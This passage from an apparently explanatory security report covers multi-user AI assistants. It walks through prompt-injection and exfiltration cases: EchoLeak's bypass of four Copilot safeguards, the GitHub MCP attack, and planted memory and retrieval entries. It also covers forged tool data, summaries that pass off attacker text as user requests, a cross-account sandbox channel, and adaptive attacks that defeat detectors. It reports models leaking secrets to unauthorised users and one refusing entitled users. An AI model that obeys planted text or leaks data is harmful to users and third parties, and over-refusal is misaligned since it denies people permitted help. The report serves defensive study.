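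The privacy scores are more worrying for containment. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have missed most of the problem. Average scores also don't show how often something leaks. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the privacy score at the end of the conversation was about 78, but the model had revealed something to an unauthorised user in 36 per cent of the episodes.

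GPT-5.2 kept the secret every time, partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. Its perfect score also depended on the presence of other users. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues reran the episodes with only one person talking to the model, it leaked secrets in 32 per cent of the episodes where that person was the attacker. They suggest that the legitimate users' messages had served as reminders of the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, by contrast, fell about three times as far over the conversation when other users took part. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that passes a test with one group will be safe with another.

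Even GLM-5.3 failed to coordinate meetings in a fifth of cases, although the task involves no attacker. Much of the difficulty comes from keeping track of separate people. When one organiser answered for everyone using their calendars, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models tested.

The users and companies in these tests are synthetic, and success rates in the meeting tests fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the users, so the exact scores may not carry over to a real office. The access-control test also creates a problem that a developer can avoid, because it puts the secret in the model's context while unauthorised people are talking to the model. With common rights, the salary file would never enter a conversation that included the engineer.

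### Moving the checks outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, describe a system that takes these decisions away from the model. It has four parts:

1. A gatekeeper, written in ordinary code, looks up what each user may see before any model runs.
2. A mediator, which is a model, plans how to respond to each user, but it can't change anyone's permissions.
3. A separate worker, also a model, writes each user's reply without seeing the other users' conversations.
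4. A compliance checker, again in ordinary code, searches each reply for protected strings. If it finds one that the recipient may not see, it replaces the reply with a refusal.

Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models on the access-control and instruction-following parts of Muses-Bench. The table shows the access-control results in per cent, averaged over 12 combinations of prompt format and attack. The "ordinary" columns give the results for a single model that serves everyone.

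| Model | Privacy, ordinary | Privacy, workers only | Privacy, with checker | Utility, ordinary | Utility, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 93.2 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 93.9 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

Fan and colleagues' test can't establish their claim that the system guarantees "unbreakable permission boundaries". The test counts a leak when a reply to an unauthorised user contains a protected string, and the checker blocks exactly those replies, so the score of 100 follows from the design. If a worker paraphrased a salary, spelled it out in words or confirmed that it was above some figure, the checker might let the reply through and the test might not count it as a leak.

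In the "workers only" column, giving each user a separate worker hardly changed privacy, so almost all of the improvement came from the string filter. Workers serving unauthorised users should not have the secret, but some leaked it, which suggests that their prompts contained it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their design copies parts of the protected material into several workers' prompts. The gatekeeper already has each user's permissions, so it could withhold the secret from those workers. That would also prevent paraphrased leaks, which the string filter misses.

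Harness-MU improved usefulness much more convincingly. All four models served authorised users far better when each user had a separate worker and the permissions came from code. Instruction following also improved, and GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 31 to 78 per cent. This comparison favours Harness-MU because the system runs the benchmark's own checks on each reply and lets the model revise it, but accuracy had already reached 72 per cent before any revision. The system uses more tokens because it writes a reply for each user, but with DeepSeek it finished 11 per cent sooner because the workers run in parallel.

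Taking decisions away from the model doesn't always help. In an experiment by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, a filter removed all requests from users without top authority before they reached the model. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but slightly lowered Qwen3-30B's, possibly because the removed messages contained useful context.

### Contamination without an attacker

Permission rules control which files the assistant reads, but a shared assistant may also remember what its users told it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how one user's harmless instruction can cause errors for another. For example, a hospital worker asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant stores this definition. When a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the assistant uses the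 stored definition and gives the wrong number.

They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in two kinds of shared system. In one, an agent wrote code to query a hospital database and stored each question and its solution in a memory that all users shared. They ran this agent on two sets of medical records, MIMIC-III and eICU. In the other, an agent helped the users of a simulated Slack workspace and could see everyone's earlier conversations. They wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user and paired each with up to three tasks for another. The agent could complete all these tasks correctly without the convention. They ran every pair three times.

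The contamination took three forms. It could change the meaning of a term, such as "last year". It could change how the agent processed data, for instance by rounding costs to whole numbers. It could also change the agent's procedure. In the Slack workspace, one user agreed that the agent should ignore messages containing links when counting activity, and the agent then left those messages out of another user's ranking.

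The table shows how often the convention spoiled the later task, in per cent. In the "sanitised" runs, a model rewrote each interaction to remove personal preferences and local definitions before the system stored it.

| Shared system | Unfiltered | Sanitised |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database, MIMIC-III | 60 | 41 |
| Hospital database, eICU | 71 | 33 |
| Slack workspace | 57 | 6 |

Sanitising worked well for conversations but much less well for the hospital agent, because the stored solutions included program code. The sanitiser removed the sentence that explained the rounding rule, but the code still rounded the numbers, and the agent copied the code. Most of the resulting errors were hard to notice. In the unfiltered eICU runs, 98 per cent of the failures were wrong answers and the rest were missing ones.

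Yang, Li and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks on related subjects, so these rates measure how often the agent misapplied a convention under those conditions, not how often a real team would run into the problem. The tests also used a single model, and newer ones are better, but even a better model couldn't determine whose definition of "last year" applied if the memory didn't record it.

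None of the protections discussed so far would have caught these errors. The stored text came from a trusted colleague, so the output wasn't toxic. Everyone was allowed to read it, so all three permission rules would have let it through. Keeping separate state for each user would prevent the problem, but the team would lose the benefit of shared memory. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest recording which user and task each entry came from, checking an entry again before using it for someone else, and writing new code instead of reusing old code.

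A record of ownership also helps with privacy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues in which searches of a pooled memory returned other users' entries. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner or checking ownership before the model saw the results each blocked this leak in tests with synthetic users. A team that wants to share some entries could store everything privately by default and let members publish individual entries to the group. A member who had to publish "last year means the past 12 months" would at least have a chance to add "for my report". (An attacker can also plant entries in a shared memory deliberately, which is a different problem.)

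### People who never joined the group

A group's members can accept risks from each other, but they can't accept risks on behalf of people outside the group. Chen and colleagues found 118 distinct risks in the 58 studies they reviewed, and recorded 123 roles that additional people played in those risks. In 23 of these roles, the people had never operated the assistant. Eight of the 23 involved people whose information appeared in a user's messages, files or other material. The other 15 mostly involved people within range of a microphone or camera, along with some who were exposed to what the assistant said or did.

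These figures count risks that researchers have described, so they don't show how often harm occurs. About 80 per cent of the 118 risks had empirical support from the study that reported them, such as an experiment or interviews, and the rest were conceptual. Just over half of the studies were preprints.

Containment protects outsiders from some of these risks. In one study, someone impersonated an assistant's owner and got it to broadcast false claims about another person. Containment would have kept those claims inside the group. But it only limits where output goes, and an assistant can harm outsiders without sending them anything. Another study in the review found that an assistant with access to someone's messages, calendar and documents could combine small traces into sensitive conclusions about people that person knows. If Ana's assistant worked out from a year of emails that Eve was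 ill and told only Ana, every permission check would pass and Eve would never know.

Bystanders can also change a request, because voice assistants sometimes mistake a nearby speaker for the user. A developer should treat speech from anyone outside the group as untrusted input, like a stranger's email. Some of the systems in the review filter out bystanders' voices or faces before the model receives the recording, which protects bystanders' privacy and removes a way to steer the assistant. Tested remedies like this are still uncommon. Chen and colleagues found them for 32 of the 118 risks, while 70 had only proposals and 16 had no recorded response.

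## How does toxic output reach people outside the boundary?

Toxic output reaches people outside a trusted group through paths that the developer forgot to check or checked for the wrong thing. In many of the cases below, the assistant had permission for every step it took. Private data left, for example, through an image that loaded automatically or through a public code repository. Planted text can also stay in a memory or a summary and take effect in a later task.

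### Outward channels the designers overlooked

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's mailbox, files and chats before answering a question, and adds what it finds to the model's context. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them, so a stranger's text can end up in the same context as confidential documents.

Researchers at Aim Labs used this opening for an attack they named EchoLeak, which Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sends the worker an email. When she later asks Copilot an ordinary question, its search may return the email along with the company's own material. The model follows the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive item in its context and write it into the address of an image, which her browser then requests.

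Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the worker doesn't have to follow a link. She does have to ask something that brings the email into the search results, so the researchers wrote one long email that touched on many common workplace topics.

Copilot had four safeguards along this path, and the attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | What it was for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Catching emails that contain instructions for a model | The email addressed its human reader and never mentioned AI |
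| Link and image filter | Removing outside addresses from answers | It missed a less common way of writing them |
| List of image hosts | Stopping the browser from loading images from unknown sites | A Microsoft service on an approved site would fetch any address |
| Source references | Telling the user which documents an answer used | The email's instructions kept it out of the references |

The browser checked that its request went to an approved image host, but not where the data went next, and the Microsoft service forwarded it to the attacker's server. The researchers had first found a similar service in SharePoint, but using it required the worker to have accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The service they then found in Teams did not require this. Willison's condition for approved lists, that no site on the list may let an attacker recover the data, would have excluded both.

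A simpler fix is to load no remote images in any answer that draws on outside text, because then nobody has to vet a list of hosts. Reader labels would also block this image request if the program treated such requests as outgoing messages. Whoever runs the attacker's server is not permitted to read the company's documents, so the program would refuse to send the request. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also recommends sandboxing the output, strengthening the filters, and better isolating untrusted text within the prompt.

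Ravia blames the way the model handles its context. He argues that an email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use data from inside it, and he calls it an "LLM scope violation" when one does. He recommends a guardrail that detects such violations while the assistant runs. Aim Labs developed such a guardrail, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. The attack also began by getting past a detector, which is a reason to prefer closing the channel.

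According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability register, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

In its article that July, Microsoft said that when a flaw is reported, it also looks for variants. A year later, the security company Varonis disclosed another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, called SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that SearchLeak combined three bugs and could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The victim had to click once on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which security tools were unlikely to flag. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* states that the company has fully mitigated the flaw and that users don't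 need to do anything. Two such leaks from one product suggest that a large application has more outward channels than its developers can easily list.

Sandboxes can have overlooked channels too. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path to the public internet from the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could send the user's messages and uploaded files out through this path without her approval. The path also worked in the other direction and could give an attacker remote control of a command line inside the sandbox. A developer who relies on a sandbox having no network access therefore has to test that it has none.

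### A tool that writes to a public place

The outward channel can also be a tool that the developer provided on purpose. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read a user's repositories and propose changes to them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) disclosed an attack that needs only those abilities. The attacker files an issue in a public repository. When the repository's owner later has an agent look at the issues, the malicious issue leads the agent to read the owner's private repositories. The agent then files a pull request (a proposed change to the code) containing the private information, and this pull request is the outward channel. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, identifies the attack as a case of the lethal trifecta.

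heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack uses no bug in the server. The agent works through the user's account, and the account covers her private repositories as well as her public ones. Every permission check passes, because she may read the private files and may also propose changes to the public project. The attack would probably not count as a flaw under GitHub's bounty rules for the server, since the agent did nothing that the user's token forbade.

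There was no boundary between the user's own repositories. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the theft, but the user would have needed a separate session for each project. Reader labels would be less restrictive. The agent could read both repositories, but once it had read a private file, the system would block it from writing anywhere visible to people who can't open that file.

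Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, who found the attack, regard it as an architectural problem. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, they say developers can avoid it by checking each action before approving it, but suspect that many choose "always allow". The private files may belong to colleagues who never used the agent, so a user who approves everything can expose their work too.

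### Stored text that enters other people's prompts

Many applications answer questions from a store of text that several people can add to. NVIDIA illustrates the risk with an application about people's favourite books. It converts each stored statement into a list of numbers that represents the statement's meaning. When someone asks what Sonia likes to read, the application does the same to the question, finds the statements with the most similar numbers and pastes them into the prompt. The model then answers from what Sonia entered.

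Suppose the application collects these statements through a web form, and an attacker types an instruction into the box for a favourite book. The attacker words it to resemble a question about reading, so the search returns it when other people ask about Sonia. The model obeys it and names the attacker's chosen book. This requires no break-in, because the form is supposed to accept text from anybody. An attacker without access to the form could plant the same text in a wiki or code repository that the application's owner is likely to copy into the store.

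NVIDIA applies the same idea to an assistant that answers questions about medicines, where a wrong answer could do far more harm than a wrong book title. Planted text could make the assistant list false side effects or recommend a dangerous dose, and every patient who asked about that medicine might receive the false answer.

The book application has no boundary between writing to the store and writing into other people's prompts. NVIDIA advises developers to limit the length of entries, parse them into a fixed format and look for entries whose numbers are unlike the rest. It also advises them to restrict who can contribute, and to consider everyone who has ever had write access to the sources. The format checks would probably catch a long instruction in a box meant for a title, but not someone who falsely entered a real title under Sonia's name. To prevent that, the application would have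 to record who wrote each entry and answer questions about Sonia only from entries that she wrote.

### Memory that outlives the session

An agent's long-term memory is also a store of text, but the agent writes it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which text gets there:

- the agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something;
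- it applies a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant;
- it summarises a long session and saves the summary;
- it turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

An attacker who controls a web page or a file can exploit each of these without accessing the memory directly. An ordinary injection works only when it is in the context, whereas planted memory needs only one successful write. Dash and colleagues cite earlier reports of such attacks on Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

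To measure the danger, researchers built a benchmark of 3,240 test cases and ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both used the model GPT-OSS-120B with default prompts and memory settings. In each case, the agent carried out a task that exposed it to the attacker's text. A separate model then judged whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If so, the agent received a related question in a new session, and the judging model checked whether the answer followed the instruction.

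The table shows percentages. "Stored" is the share of attacks that reached the memory, and "followed" is the share of stored instructions that affected the later session.

| What the attacker planted | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, followed | HERMES, stored | HERMES, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct order to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| An order that waits for the user to say yes | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
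| A claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| A false fact that seems worth saving | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| A made-up record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| An extra step in a procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | 34.3 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

An attack fully succeeds only if the agent stores the instruction and later follows it. Multiplying the two rates for each row gives the chance of this, which averages about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES.

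Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to the programs' design, since the model was the same. HERMES has a looser rule for what to save, and it summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also copies the memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is always in the context, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. These features help HERMES learn from experience, but they also make it easier to attack.

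Procedures carry an additional risk in HERMES because the agent revises them as it uses them. If a procedure with a planted step runs without an error, the agent treats all its steps as tested and builds later versions around them. Dash and colleagues warn that the planted step then becomes harder to separate from the useful ones, though they didn't measure the effect over many revisions.

The exact rates may not apply to other models. In the email, Slack and web cases, the prompt also included the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted, whereas in practice the agent would fetch it with a tool. *MemPoison* (2026) tested more models, both open and proprietary, and likewise found that planted memory remains effective across different memory systems. Defences that check an entry as the agent writes it were much weaker against attacks more complicated than direct corruption. *MemoryDojo*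 (2026), another benchmark, tracks how widely the attacker's intended behaviour recurs in later tasks.

Dash and colleagues exclude memory that several users share, so their results describe spread from one session to the next, not from one person to another. If a team shared a memory that loaded automatically, as in HERMES, a stranger's text that one member's agent had saved would enter every other member's system prompt. (Colleagues can also contaminate such a memory by accident.)

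Giving each user a separate memory does not remove the problem. Suppose a worker's assistant saves a stranger's instruction on Monday without labeling it as untrusted. On Tuesday, the worker asks the assistant to write an announcement for the whole company, and it reads nothing new from outside. A system that labels only new input would treat Tuesday's context as clean, even though it contains the saved instruction, and would publish whatever the stranger had arranged.

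The fix is to store each entry with the labels of everything that contributed to it. Loading a planted entry then makes the new session's output toxic, so the announcement stays with the worker. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from so the system can quarantine entries from untrusted sources. They also suggest narrower rules about what the agent may save.

Scanning incoming text for instructions helps less. The best detector tested, PromptArmor, flagged 84 per cent of attacks that left recognisable patterns in the text, but only 43 per cent of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks made little difference.

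### Summaries that lose track of who said what

A long session can lose the same information even when the system has no long-term memory. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. The original messages had separate roles for the user and for tool results, but the summary mixes material from all of them in a single text.

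In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the software inserted the resulting summary as a user message.

Progent, a defence for agents, reads the user's request before the agent uses any tools and writes a policy listing the tool calls that the request justifies. A program outside the model then blocks all other tool calls. If the latest user message is really a summary, the policy permits whatever the summary appears to request.

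Fei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a banking agent how much she spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. The agent attempts the payment, but Progent, the check meant to contain such attacks, refuses it because her question didn't call for any transfer. The software then compacts the conversation into a summary that lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Although every component is working as designed, Progent treats this as a request and permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

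One experiment gave Progent different messages in a set of simulated banking tasks to test whether the role or the text was responsible. Each time, the user asked the agent in the next message to continue where it had left off.

| What Progent had to read | Policy became wider | Policy allowed the attacker's transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The follow-up message alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, repeated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
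| The summary, as a user message | 21 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| The summary, as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Progent normally writes one policy for the whole session. Under that fixed policy, the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, so Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, which raised the number to 41 of 60. Their experiment therefore tested a more useful version of Progent than its developers' own. AlignmentCheck, an auditor that judges whether an action serves the user's request, had the same weakness. It allowed the attacker's transfer in 42 of 180 cases when the summary had kept the account number, and in 8 of 162 when it hadn't.

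A better summarising model solves only part of the problem. Newer models kept the attacker's account number in their summaries more often than an older model did. When the number came from an injected instruction, they marked it as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries, and Progent then usually left the account out of its policy. But when the attacker wrote the number as plain data, such as an account for paying rent, the models usually didn't mark it.

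Fei and colleagues tested this with a user who gave her landlord's correct account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different number. After compaction, she asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker in 91 per cent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 per cent with another. Policies written from her own words never allowed it. In a further test, an agent acting under a policy written from the summary made the wrong payment in 33 of 80 runs.

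They also prove a limit on what any system can do if it sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the policy allows a payment to the account in a legitimate notice, and $p_A$ the probability that it allows one to the account in a forged notice. Let $P_L$ and $P_A$ be the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. Then

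$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two cases look identical and 1 when a reader could always tell them apart. If the forged notice is a perfect imitation, the system will accept it exactly as often as it accepts real ones. Rewording the summary can't change this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell a forged notice from a real one.

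Leaving account numbers out of the summary doesn't solve the problem either. The policy may then not name a recipient, which allows a payment to anyone. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries without the attacker's account number, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer.

The missing boundary is between what the user said and what a model wrote about it. Fei and colleagues restore it by giving the agent and the policy-writer different texts:

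1. When a message arrives from the user, the software attaches a code computed with a secret key, which later proves that nobody has altered the message.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies the user's messages word for word and adds a second code for the complete list in its original order. The rest of the conversation can go into the summary.
3. Before a new policy is written, another program checks the codes and confirms that no message is missing. The policy-writer sees only these messages, while the agent still reads the summary.

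If any check fails, the policy permits nothing. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but can't shape what it is allowed to do. The order and completeness of the list matter because an attacker might replay an old request or remove a later message in which the user cancelled a payment.

Fei and colleagues then reran 40 attacked tasks. Without this protection, the attacker's action succeeded in 7 of them when the summary served as the user's message. With it, none succeeded while the agent read the summary. Some policies still allowed the attacker's transfer because the user's request did not specify the recipient. If a payment's details come from a document, a forged document can still misdirect the payment.

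The protection exists only in a research implementation. Fei and colleagues report that since 15 October 2026, the reviewer that approves actions in Codex has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. They tested the reviewer by rewriting a saved summary to state that the user had requested a payment. The earlier version of the reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the later one approved none.

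Summaries can also include false claims of authorisation without an attacker's involvement. A Codex user reported that a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised.

### Messages between agents

Software that runs several agents routinely passes toxic output between them. One agent may search the web and report to another that has access to the company's email. Text that a stranger put on the web then reaches the second agent in a message from an agent it works with. If the first agent has rewritten the text as a report, the wording may not reveal where it came from.

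The message can even arrive with the user's authority. In Claude Code, an agent can delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, which runs in its own session. Fei and colleagues examined 78 records of such sessions, each of which began with a prompt that the first agent had written and the software delivered as a user message. A policy written from that prompt would be based on the first agent's words, which an attacker may have influenced. Reports that the sub-agent sends back can also be mistaken for the user's words if the software passes them on as user messages.

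Fei and colleagues did not test their attack with several agents. They argue that their mathematical results apply to any text the software wrongly attributes to the user, and they list sub-agent reports among the settings still to be measured. Their nearest test used a single agent built with smolagents, a framework that gives tool results the user's role by default. A relayed report would cause the same misattribution. In that test, Progent's policy named the attacker's account in all 16 banking tasks, and the attacker's action succeeded in 11.

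A chain of agents can spread an injection further if each steered agent passes it on. Suppose that every steered agent writes to $k$ others, and that each message has a probability $q$ of steering its reader. The expected number of newly steered agents after $n$ rounds is

$$(kq)^n$$

If $k$ is 10 and $q$ is 5 per cent, each steered agent steers half an agent on average, and the injection usually dies out. If $q$ rises to 20 per cent, the expected number of newly steered agents doubles each round and reaches 32 after five rounds. These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes there are always new agents to reach and that each message succeeds or fails independently. Agents that run on the same model may well be vulnerable to the same text, so an injection that works on one might work on most of them.

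Detectors and better training lower $q$, which slows the spread but doesn't limit how far it goes. Containment limits who can receive the messages, so in a trusted group of five people with one assistant each, an injection can steer at most five assistants, even if every message succeeds.

In automated software development, a chain of agents can affect people far beyond those who run it. For example, a project might have one agent that reads new issues and writes tasks, a second that changes the code, and a third that publishes the result. A stranger files an issue, and the first agent turns it into an ordinary-looking task. The second agent never sees the stranger's text, so a rule that restricts agents after they read issues doesn't apply to it. If nobody reviews the change, the third agent delivers it to everyone who installs the software.

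The missing boundary here is a label on the message. Proof of which agent sent the message stops outsiders from forging it, but an authentic message from a steered agent is still toxic. The message needs to carry the labels of everything its sender had read, and the receiving agent's context has to take on those labels. In the software project, the task's labels would then still include the stranger as a possible author, and the system would hold the change for a person to review before publication. The rule that delegation can only narrow permissions applies here too, so a web-reading agent can't get access to email by asking for it.

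### Infrastructure beneath isolated sessions

Two sessions can share a channel that neither the users nor the application's designers think of as a place to store text. Check Point found one beneath ChatGPT in 2026. It published its report, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, on 8 September, according to OffSeq's summary of the same title (2026).

ChatGPT runs code in a container, a sandbox that belongs to one user's session. Containers of different accounts can't communicate directly. They sometimes need to install software, but OpenAI didn't want to give them direct internet access for this. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that they instead fetched packages from an internal server running JFrog Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software.

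That server also let containers attach small notes, called properties, to the items it stored, and any container could read another container's notes. Check Point wrote a note from one account's container and read it moments later from a different account's container. One container could split larger amounts of data across several notes for another to reassemble.

The shared server did not let an attacker into someone else's session by itself. Several conditions had to hold:

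- The attacker left instructions in the notes.
- The victim received a prompt or a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look there.
- ChatGPT obeyed those instructions during one of its ordinary replies.
- The victim's session had something worth stealing, such as private messages or access to connected apps.

In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT. In a single turn, ChatGPT retrieved email data and left it where the attacker's session could collect it. The victim saw a normal answer to her question. If she had not connected any apps, the attacker could still have obtained what she had told ChatGPT in the conversation.

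Unlike the path that Check Point Research had reported in March, the leak didn't need a route to the internet, so blocking outside connections would not have stopped it. The attacker was another customer, whose container had the same legitimate access to the package server as the victim's.

OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had decommissioned the server. The channel was no longer available when Check Point completed its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*. TechRadar reports that Check Point warns other AI platforms may have the same kind of flaw.

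The package server had no boundary between accounts. The containers needed to read packages, but they had no evident need to write notes that other accounts could see. Such a service should give containers read-only access or, if they have to write, keep a separate area for each account. Ji and colleagues' argument for isolating users fails here as it did in their smart home, because the users share a tool.

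Developers can test for such channels without a language model. They can write a unique string from one account's container to every service that container can reach, then search for the string from a second account. If they find it, the two accounts are not isolated, whatever instructions the model has received.

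## How well does containment hold up, and what does it cost?

Most of the AgentDojo results described so far come from fixed attack texts, but a real attacker can study a defence and rewrite attacks that fail. Researchers have run adaptive tests, which allow for this rewriting, on two kinds of defence. One kind relies on a model or a filter to recognise or ignore injected instructions. The other kind, which containment depends on, is called an out-of-band defence and uses a program outside the model to decide what the agent may do.

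### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 defences of the first kind, some built to stop jailbreaks and the rest to stop prompt injection. Automated attacks adapted to each defence by proposing a text, scoring the result and revising it. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in a competition. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but these attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads, let through 2 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. Three of the four injection detectors failed over 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent. In a subset of scenarios, the automated attacks succeeded in 69 per cent of cases,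 and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had large computing budgets and, against the detectors, could see the detector's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with much less computing power and information. A model wrote each injection and had six attempts to improve it, using only its success rate as feedback. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent of these attacks got past it.

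*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) compares several out-of-band defences on paper but reports an adaptive attack on only one, Progent. The attacker knew how Progent works and could write text that the agent would read, but could not alter the user's request, the agent's model or the program that enforces the policy.

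Progent's one obvious weak point is that a model writes its policy. In the default settings, that model can also widen the policy after seeing what a tool returns. The adaptive attack targeted this step by presenting the malicious action as routine and already authorised. The table shows averages over three runs, in per cent. "Tasks done" is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack.

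| Application | Attacks succeed, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks done, no defence | Tasks done, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

Few attacks succeeded against Progent, but the test was not demanding. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the soft wording meant to persuade the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. If so, the low success rate partly reflects a weak attack. They used one handwritten attack, eight user tasks per application and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that didn't follow the workspace injections even without a defence. They don't explain why some attacks succeeded. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and their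 company builds security tools of this type.

AutoDojo, a broader test with ten defences and five models, supports the same conclusion. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time against an undefended agent and 7.7 per cent of the time against Progent. DRIFT fixes a plan in advance but also uses a model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent for fixed attacks. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Ma and colleagues argue that no rewording can defeat CaMeL or ROPE, a system that several of them helped to build, as long as the policies are correct. Both systems check where a value came from, which rewording doesn't change.

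A containment system can run outside the agent's model and still depend on another model. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks how sensitive data moves between agents, but uses a language model to reconstruct the context. Its developers tested it with adaptive attacks, including hiding the data's path and splitting it across agents, and 21 to 25 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

### Forging the facts an agent relies on

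All these attacks try to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind that instead falsifies the information the agent uses to do the user's task. For instance, a mail tool gives the model each email as a set of fields, with punctuation to show where the sender's name ends and the body begins. An ordinary program reads that punctuation by strict rules, but a language model reads it loosely, so text in the body of a stranger's email can look to the model like a second email, sent by Alice. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever Alice wants, it will carry out the stranger's request.

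They demonstrated three such attacks on products:

- In Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, a product review led the agent to press "Buy Now" when it was trying to open more reviews.
- In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a stranger's comment on GitHub appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the agent ran the stranger's command on the developer's computer.
- In the same three coding agents, the description of a proposed code change included a forged record of the agent fetching the code, with harmless code as the result. The agent reviewed the harmless code, judged it safe and merged the real change, which it had never read.

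In each case, nothing separates the data a tool guarantees, such as an author's name, from the text a stranger typed. Training models better to resist injected instructions doesn't create that separation. When Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo with no added defence, ordinary injections succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time and forged data 49.1 per cent of the time. They then tried 108 forged-data attacks against a range of defences.

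| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, % | Why they succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, an injection detector | 50.0 | The text contained no instruction to detect |
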